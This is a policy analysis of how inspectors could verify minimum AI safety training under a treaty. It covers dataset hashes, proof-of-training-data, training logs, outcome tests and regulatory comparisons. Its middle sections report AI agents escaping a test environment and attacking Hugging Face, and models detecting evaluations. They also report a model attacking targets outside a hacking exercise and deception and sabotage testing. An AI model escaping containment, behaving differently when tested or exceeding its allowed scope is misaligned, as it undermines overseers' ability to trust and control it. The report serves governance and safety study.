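An inspector can check a minimum number of safety examples without judging the purpose of a whole research project. Before training, the developer fixes the dataset and calculates its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one word of the data changes. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second dataset with the same hash. The developer sends the hash to the inspector, who learns nothing useful about the examples from it but can later confirm that the developer has not replaced them.

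The developer can also hash each example separately, combine the hashes in pairs, and keep combining the results until one hash remains. The developer can then prove that a single example belonged to the original set, while keeping the rest of the data secret, by revealing that example and a few of the intermediate hashes, about a dozen for a set of 2,400.

An inspector could visit the developer, choose 100 examples at random, read them on an isolated computer and leave without copies. If 5% of the examples were blank or irrelevant, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one. If 1% were, the chance would be 63%. Sampling also catches crude padding. If a developer had stretched 240 original examples to 2,400 by wording each one ten ways, a sample of 100 would contain, on average, nearly 19 pairs that came from the same original.

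A hash and a sample show what is in the dataset, but not whether the developer trained on it. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers could in theory make verifiable statements about their training data but tended to make general claims that nobody could verify. This was especially true of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which use much of the safety data.

### Proof that the developer used the data

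Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They define a proof-of-training-data as any procedure that lets a developer convince an inspector of which data produced a model. In their version, the developer hands over a training transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training). The inspector's tests should, with high probability, accept a true transcript and reject a false one, even if the developer used a great deal of computing power to forge it.

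The most direct test is to repeat the training. A government that did this for every developer would need as much computing for its audits as all the developers together, so Choi and colleagues repeat only selected segments. The inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer declared for the next segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences. The inspector therefore calculates

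> reproduction error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance the model moved during the segment.

If the model moved 10 units in both versions and the two results are 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The inspector accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed limit.

A cheaper test uses the fact that a model fits examples it has just trained on unusually well. Choi and colleagues found that this effect is strongest at the first checkpoint after the model sees an example, and then fades. The inspector measures how much the model's fit to each declared example improved during the segment, and does the same for similar examples that were not in the training data. This gives an upper limit on the fraction of the declared examples that the developer skipped:

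> skipped fraction ≤ share of declared examples with low improvement ÷ share of unseen examples with low improvement

Suppose "low" means the bottom tenth of the unseen examples. If 1% of the declared examples fall in that range, the developer skipped at most about 10% of them. If 4.6% do, it may have skipped up to 46%. The inspector needs only a small sample for this estimate, so the test can cover every segment. Choi and colleagues demonstrated the effect in GPT-2 and in Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger models.

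To check a minimum dose, an inspector could apply this test to the safety examples alone. The unseen examples would have to be safety examples too. Otherwise, the inspector might mistake a general improvement at refusing for evidence that the model had been trained on these particular requests.

A developer might also try to construct a false training history that leads to the real model, either by choosing a starting point close to the finished model or by inventing data that push the model in the right direction. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues have the developer commit in advance to the random seed, a number that determines the starting point and the order of the data. Their methods can add as little as 1.3% to the computing used in training. The researchers say the methods are not provably robust and present them as a first proposal for others to attack and improve.

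The tests detect large omissions better than small changes. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient inspector will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. An inspector could therefore confirm that a developer used most of its 2,400 safety examples but miss the few contradictory ones that can reverse a model's behaviour, as they did in Baines and colleagues' experiment.

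The inspector in this scheme also sees the training data and the model, and has to keep them secret. Rival governments are unlikely to accept that. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed similar checks for a public trust that licenses training data, and predicted that developers would hesitate, for commercial reasons, to reveal their transcripts. The network-tap design is a later attempt to solve this problem. Its evaluation environment would check the work and release only the facts that both sides had agreed to disclose. In 2025 the UN board listed the origin of training data among the properties that inspectors could verify now or soon.

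Even perfect proof that the developer used the data would not show that the data was good. A developer could pass every test described here with a dataset like Li and colleagues' harmless look-alikes, which produced a much less safe model than their harmful requests did.

### Records of training stages

A required stage leaves the same evidence as a dataset, but the inspector must also confirm the order of the stages and how the developer ran each one. The developer's software could write a log entry at the start and end of every stage, with hashes of the data, the code and the model, and sign it with a digital key. The signature shows who made the entry and that nobody has altered it since. If the developer sends each entry to the inspector as soon as the software writes it, the developer can't later insert a stage that never happened. The developer can still sign a false entry, so the inspector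 also needs checkpoints to test.

The entries should form a chain in which each stage begins with the exact model the previous one produced. A break in the chain means the developer trained or edited the model without recording it. This would help with the problem of monthly updates, because an inspector could follow the chain from the version that passed the final check to the one customers are using.

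The training settings matter as well as the data, because a developer could run every safety example through the model but make each adjustment so small that the model hardly changes. Choi and colleagues build on Shavit's 2023 framework for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. That framework defined the harder problem of proving the whole training transcript, including these settings, but did not solve it. An inspector who has copies of the model from before and after a training stage can at least test whether that stage changed the model.

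Safety fine-tuning uses so little compute that a compute share is a poor measure of it, but this also makes repeating the stage much more practical than it is for pretraining. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning run took about one GPU-hour, so an inspector could repeat it in full many times.

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model writes its own answers, so a tiny difference early in the run can change later answers and the training that follows. The inspector would need the graders and any tools the model used, and would probably have to check short segments. Suppose a run has 200 segments and the inspector repeats 10, chosen at random after the developer has handed over the record. The inspector has a 66% chance of picking at least one false segment if 20 are false, but only a 5% chance if one is. The same records would show what information the graders received, which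 could also support a ban on grading a model's chain of thought.

To check a filtering stage, an inspector could run the declared filter on a sample of the raw text and confirm that the documents it flags are missing from the committed dataset. This check covers only the declared data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* raises the possibility that a developer trains on private data before the declared data. To rule this out, the inspector would need a record that goes back to the model's random starting point, which a company that builds on someone else's base model may not have.

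Even with good records, the inspector has to take it partly on trust that the chain includes all the training and that customers are using the model at the end of it. Comparing the public service's answers with the recorded model's would help check the second point, but the answers would not match exactly because companies add filters and vary their instructions to the model.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

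Most of the simple tools exist, but few are ready for use between rivals. Power meters, chip inventories and logs are ordinary parts of running a data centre, but the company that runs it controls all three.

| Tool | State of development | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and digital signatures | In everyday use | That nobody has changed a dataset or record since a certain date |
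| Power meters, chip inventories and company logs | In use, under the company's control | Total computing |
| Confidential computing | Available in recent chips, but not secure against every state | A result, without revealing the data behind it |
| Proof-of-training-data | Research prototype, tested on small models | That training used most of the declared data |
| Dean and Larsen's audit | Proposal of November 2026 | How a company divides its computing |
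| Network taps with repeated computation | Proposed design | That declared work took place |
| Verification built into future chips | Proposal, and experts disagree about feasibility | Potentially any agreed fact about a computation |

The UN board reports that experts disagree about building hardware that rival states could use for these checks. Some estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. The board expects sophisticated checks inside chips to take a few years to reach enough of the world's computing, and suggests starting with self-reporting and cryptographic records. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, IFP, August 2026) recommends a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, hardware for testing them and one fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends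 that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing without their cooperation. Such monitoring might reveal a hidden data centre, but it would probably reveal little about how much of the work inside was for safety.

Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that early research and changes in state policy could make later agreements easier by reducing verification costs and security concerns. For a minimum dose, the most useful early trial would probably be a full check of one fine-tuning stage, from the dataset hash to the repeated run. The computing would cost little, and two governments could practise on an open model with no secrets.

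The ratings below are for a foreign inspector who has the company's cooperation but does not trust it.

| Measure | How well an inspector could check it | How much it says about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Compute share | **Poorly.** Chip counts and electricity give a fairly good total, but the safety part depends on what the work was for. A 6-point error could cover more than half of a 10% minimum. | **Little.** Small training runs can change behaviour a great deal, and nobody has measured how much safety a company gains from a larger share. |
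| Data volume | **Moderately.** Hashes and samples work now. Proof that the developer used the data is still a prototype and requires access to secrets. | **Some, at low doses.** The first one or two thousand examples usually help, but the choice of examples can matter more than the number. |
| Required stages | **Fairly well for fine-tuning**, which an inspector can repeat in full. Reinforcement learning, and updates after the final check, are harder. | **Some, depending on the stage.** Filtering out dangerous knowledge can last, but later training can undo much of what other stages achieve. |

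## Minimum inputs compared with tests of the finished model

A treaty could set a standard for how the finished model behaves and let developers decide how much safety training to do. Inspectors would need a good set of tests and access to the model, but not the training logs. The main objections are that such tests happen only after training and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

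### The case for counting inputs

Inspectors can count safety examples, or confirm that a training stage took place, before the model is finished, but they can't test the finished model until a possibly dangerous model exists. Rodriguez (2026), in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, points out that by then hackers could steal it, or a capable model might try to escape.

Testing a model can also be dangerous. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their isolated environment during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. A minimum dose rule could at least require some safety training before any such test, though nobody knows how much would have prevented the attack.

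An input count also doesn't depend on evaluation awareness, which is whether the model detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell whether records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models picked out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The results also depended on which questions the models were asked, so a tester who asks the wrong ones can underestimate how well a model recognises tests.

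OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable released model, describes how awareness of being evaluated affected one outside test. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage in six simulated environments. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because Apollo had only three days for testing. Transformer (2026) adds that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so the true rate of awareness may be higher.

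More safety training may make tests less reliable. After OpenAI and Apollo trained models against covert actions, the models recognised more often that they were being tested. A developer could therefore increase the dose and see better test results without knowing how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

### The case for testing the result

Outcome tests measure what governments care about, and they give developers a reason to find better methods. Anthropic's 3 million tokens of advice chats worked about as well as 85 million tokens of agent scenarios. Under an outcome test, a developer who discovered this could use the smaller dataset, but under a minimum of 85 million tokens it would have to add another 82 million. Rodriguez compares a limit on computing to a limit on a car's fuel, which stops working once engineers build a more efficient engine. Better methods would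 instead make a minimum dose higher than necessary.

A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently in it. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, according to its report, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but most other results barely changed. The model may also detect misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

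Testers can also make their tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use of AI and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continue them with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's environments. When another model was shown a real session and one of Astra's simulated sessions and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

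In these tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The relative difference was about the same when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. This suggests that awareness of being tested doesn't explain Astra's better result, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A foreign inspector would find it hard to repeat this comparison, because the tasks use a company's private work.

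Failing a test is usually stronger evidence than passing one. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. Counting safety examples would not have revealed this. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and if it attacked only for that reason, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. A model that suspects it is in a simulation can therefore look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

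### When a minimum dose works: the example of milk

In some fields, regulators can rely on a minimum dose. Dairies pasteurise milk by heating it to at least 72°C for 15 seconds, and an inspector with a reliable temperature record has good reason to think the milk is safe. The rule works because the target microbes are known, scientists have measured how heat kills them, and milk is fairly uniform.

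The target is *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever. The Codex Alimentarius, the international food code, treats it as the most heat-resistant microbe of concern in milk, apart from those that form spores. Heating that destroys it also destroys less resistant ones, such as the bacteria that cause tuberculosis. At a constant temperature, the number of survivors falls approximately as

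> *N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × 10^(−*t* ÷ *D*),

where *t* is the heating time and *D* is the time it takes to kill 90% of the bacteria. The code asks for at least a 100,000-fold reduction. To achieve this in 15 seconds, *D* can be no more than 3 seconds. Because scientists also know how *D* changes with temperature, dairies can heat milk to 63°C for 30 minutes instead. US rules require a higher temperature for richer or sweetened milk products, since fat and sugar protect the bacteria.

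Safety training doesn't meet these conditions well. No single kind of bad behaviour is so resistant to training that removing it guarantees the others are gone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, avoided blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations. Additional training examples have less effect after the first few thousand, whereas another 3 seconds of heat would kill 90% of the remaining bacteria. Models and safety data also vary far more than milk does.

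Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data comes closest to pasteurisation. It targets a defined body of text, and its effect can last, at least in small models, but it does not prevent deception or other harmful behaviour.

Besides giving milk a minimum dose of heat, dairies test it for an enzyme that proper heating destroys, and they have to keep it clean afterwards. In 1985, pasteurised milk from a dairy near Chicago caused more than 16,000 confirmed cases of salmonella, probably because it had come into contact with raw milk. Later fine-tuning can similarly undo safety training that a developer carried out correctly.

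### Quantities in Chinese, European and Californian rules

China has the most detailed numerical rules for AI training data, but they do not set a minimum amount of safety training. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, sets out how companies should assess a service before they file it with the authorities. A national standard on the same subject, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025.

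| What the rules measure | TC260, 2024 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or "unhealthy" content in a data source | At most 5% | At most 5% |
| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items, 96% must pass | 4,000 items each of text, images and so on, 96% must pass |
| Training data checked by software | 10% of the data, 98% must pass | 10% of each type, 98% must pass |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions, 90% must pass | The same |
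| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, at least 95% refused | The same |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, at most 5% refused | The same |
| Amount of safety training | None specified | None specified |

The sample sizes set how much data a company must check, and the pass rates set how much of that data may be bad. GB/T 45654-2025 mentions safety fine-tuning only as an example of a measure companies may take. Its main text includes the 5% limit and the 90% pass rate for answers. The other sample sizes and pass rates are in an appendix "for reference".

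These pass rates are fairly lenient for dangerous material. A dataset of a billion documents could contain 40 million bad ones and still reach 96%. A model can also pass by luck when the sample is small. One that would refuse 93% of all the questions it should refuse has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% on a sample of 300.

The rules define safety by listing 31 risks, including discrimination and privacy violations but also inciting subversion of state power and harming the national image. Many other governments would reject part of that list, so two countries could adopt the same 90% pass rate and still test for different things. A minimum number of inputs would have the same problem, because the countries would also disagree on what counts as a safety example.

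TC260 lets companies assess themselves with questions they have written. GB/T 45654-2025 also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If a company used the same questions in its official assessment, a high score would be weak evidence of how the model answers new ones. An international outcome test would need questions that developers have never seen.

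The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does not specify an amount of safety training. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the most serious risks, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and take suitable measures, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. They are also expected to give their risk staff adequate resources, including computing power, but the code does not specify what share.

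California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. It doesn't specify how much safety training a model should have or what score it must reach. The EU and California do use training compute to decide which models their strictest rules cover. California's total includes later fine-tuning, so safety training adds slightly to the compute that can bring a developer under the law.

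Both systems let companies write many of their own standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, found that published frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. The experts asked several companies for measurable risk thresholds, which are closer to an outcome test than to a minimum dose.

### How states behave under share pledges

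Governments have long pledged to spend a fixed share of national income on things such as defence and foreign aid. In 2014, NATO members spending less than 2% of their gross domestic product on defence agreed to aim to move towards that level within ten years. Three members met the target that year, and about two thirds did in 2024. NATO estimated that every member with armed forces would meet it in 2025. The pledge may have contributed to the increase, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine probably contributed more.

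Members also argued over what counted. In 2016, a British parliamentary committee criticised the government for reaching 2% partly by counting items it had previously left out, such as war pensions, although NATO's rules allowed this. In 2025, NATO raised the target to 5% by 2035 and let members count up to 1.5 percentage points of related spending, such as infrastructure, towards it. Italian officials soon suggested that a planned bridge to Sicily might qualify. Spain said it could meet its military obligations by spending 2.1%.

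Compliance with the aid target is much worse. In 1970, the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid by the middle of the decade. In 2024, only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden did so, and the main Western donors together gave 0.33%. Donors may count as aid some of the costs of supporting refugees at home during the refugees' first year, and these costs took up more than a quarter of Britain's aid in 2022 and 2023. Britain made 0.7% a legal duty in 2015 but cut its aid to 0.5% from 2021. The main legal consequence of missing the target was that a minister had to explain why to Parliament.

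A safety compute share would face the same problems without the common definitions and statistical offices that let NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publish comparable spending figures. Even within a single company, OpenAI's 20% pledge led to similar disputes over what counted. NATO also gives its members separate targets for the forces they must be able to provide, because a defence budget doesn't show whether an army can fight.

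### Four clauses applied to one developer

Suppose a developer must use at least 2,400 safety examples and 10% of its research computing for safety. It meets both minimums, with 3,000 examples and 11%. Inspectors then give its model 1,000 harmful requests the developer has never seen, and allow at most 5% unsafe answers. The model answers 12% unsafely, failing on 21 of 700 plainly worded requests and 99 of 300 jailbreaks. Its safety data contained almost no jailbreaks.

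Here is how four possible treaty clauses would treat this developer:

| Clause | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input minimum alone | The developer may release the model | Nobody has to run the test or act on the 12% |
| Outcome test alone | The developer must improve the model first, by any method | A model may pass by recognising the test |
| Minimum plus test | The developer must improve the model first and keep to the minimum | A developer with a better method still has to use the full dose |
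| Disclosure with a review date | The developer may release the model after publishing its inputs and test result | Nothing stops a dangerous model before the review |

If the law sets only a minimum input, the developer has no legal reason to fix the jailbreaks. It could double its safety data by adding plainly worded requests and appear twice as careful by that measure.

An outcome test would point the developer directly to the problem, but the treaty would have to limit repeated attempts. Suppose the developer improves the model until its true rate of unsafe answers is 6%, still above the limit. The model would then have about a one in ten chance of passing each new test of 1,000 questions, and about a two in three chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

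Adding the minimum to the test doesn't change whether this developer may release its model, because the test already blocks it. The training records would help inspectors see why the model failed, but inspectors could require those records without setting a minimum. The minimum affects only developers that pass the test with less safety training than it requires. Suppose 100 models pass, of which 10 are unsafe. If 5 of the 10 unsafe models and 9 of the 90 safe ones fall below the minimum, it stops half of the unsafe models that the test missed. Nobody knows how closely dose is related to safety among models that pass. If the two are unrelated, the minimum might stop 1 unsafe model and 9 safe ones.

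TC260 lets a company depart from a requirement if it explains what it did instead and proves that the alternative is just as safe. A treaty could borrow this provision to reduce the burden on developers with better methods. A developer below the minimum would have to provide stronger evidence, such as tests on realistic tasks, but it wouldn't have to add useless examples. However, inspectors would again depend on tests.

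Disclosure with a review date makes sense while nobody knows the right number. After two years, the parties could review the rule by comparing the inputs and test results of many commercial models. They would need to treat the figures carefully, since audit error could make the developer's 11% several points too high. The clause could expire unless renewed, so an outdated number wouldn't stay in force by default. This approach is a poor choice for models that could cause a catastrophe within those two years.

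### Agreements between companies, and evaluators inside them

Companies that agree among themselves on a minimum safety share could break competition law. Holland & Knight explains that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors that only restricts output as illegal in itself, and even a good safety reason is unlikely to change that. But they weigh the benefits of a restriction against the harm to competition if it is part of a legitimate joint project. In a 1978 case that the firm cites, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to protect public safety.

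The firm distinguishes between an agreement to slow down and an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A minimum safety share could resemble either. If companies agreed on a 10% share and could meet it by buying more chips, they would not directly limit their other work. AI Futures Project's example percentages would leave at most 5% for capabilities research, and a court could easily see that as a limit on innovation. Companies that exchanged detailed compute records to check on each other might create another antitrust problem.

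US law only partly protects joint research, so Holland & Knight considers government involvement, and possibly new legislation, important. A treaty that governments put into national law would largely avoid this problem, because companies would be following a legal requirement rather than a private agreement. This is a good reason to leave binding shares to states.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a check that needs neither a fixed share nor an agreement between competitors. His September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposes three steps, the first of which is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies with lasting, employee-like access. They would check safety practices, report incidents as they happen, and assess how models behave. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. The later steps, coordination among companies in democracies and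 then between governments worldwide, raise the antitrust and treaty problems again.

An embedded evaluator could have noticed during training that the developer's 3,000 examples contained almost no jailbreaks. With access to a company's internal work, evaluators could also compare how a model behaves in tests and in ordinary use. But their judgements are harder to compare between companies than a number is, and rival governments would have to trust those judgements or send their own evaluators. Companies may also limit what evaluators can publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

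Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Banks must also hold a minimum amount of capital, so the comparison supports combining supervisors with fixed requirements at least as much as it supports relying on supervisors alone. Bank supervisors also have legal powers, yet they may still fail to act in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. An evaluator who works inside an AI company only by invitation would have even less power to delay a release.
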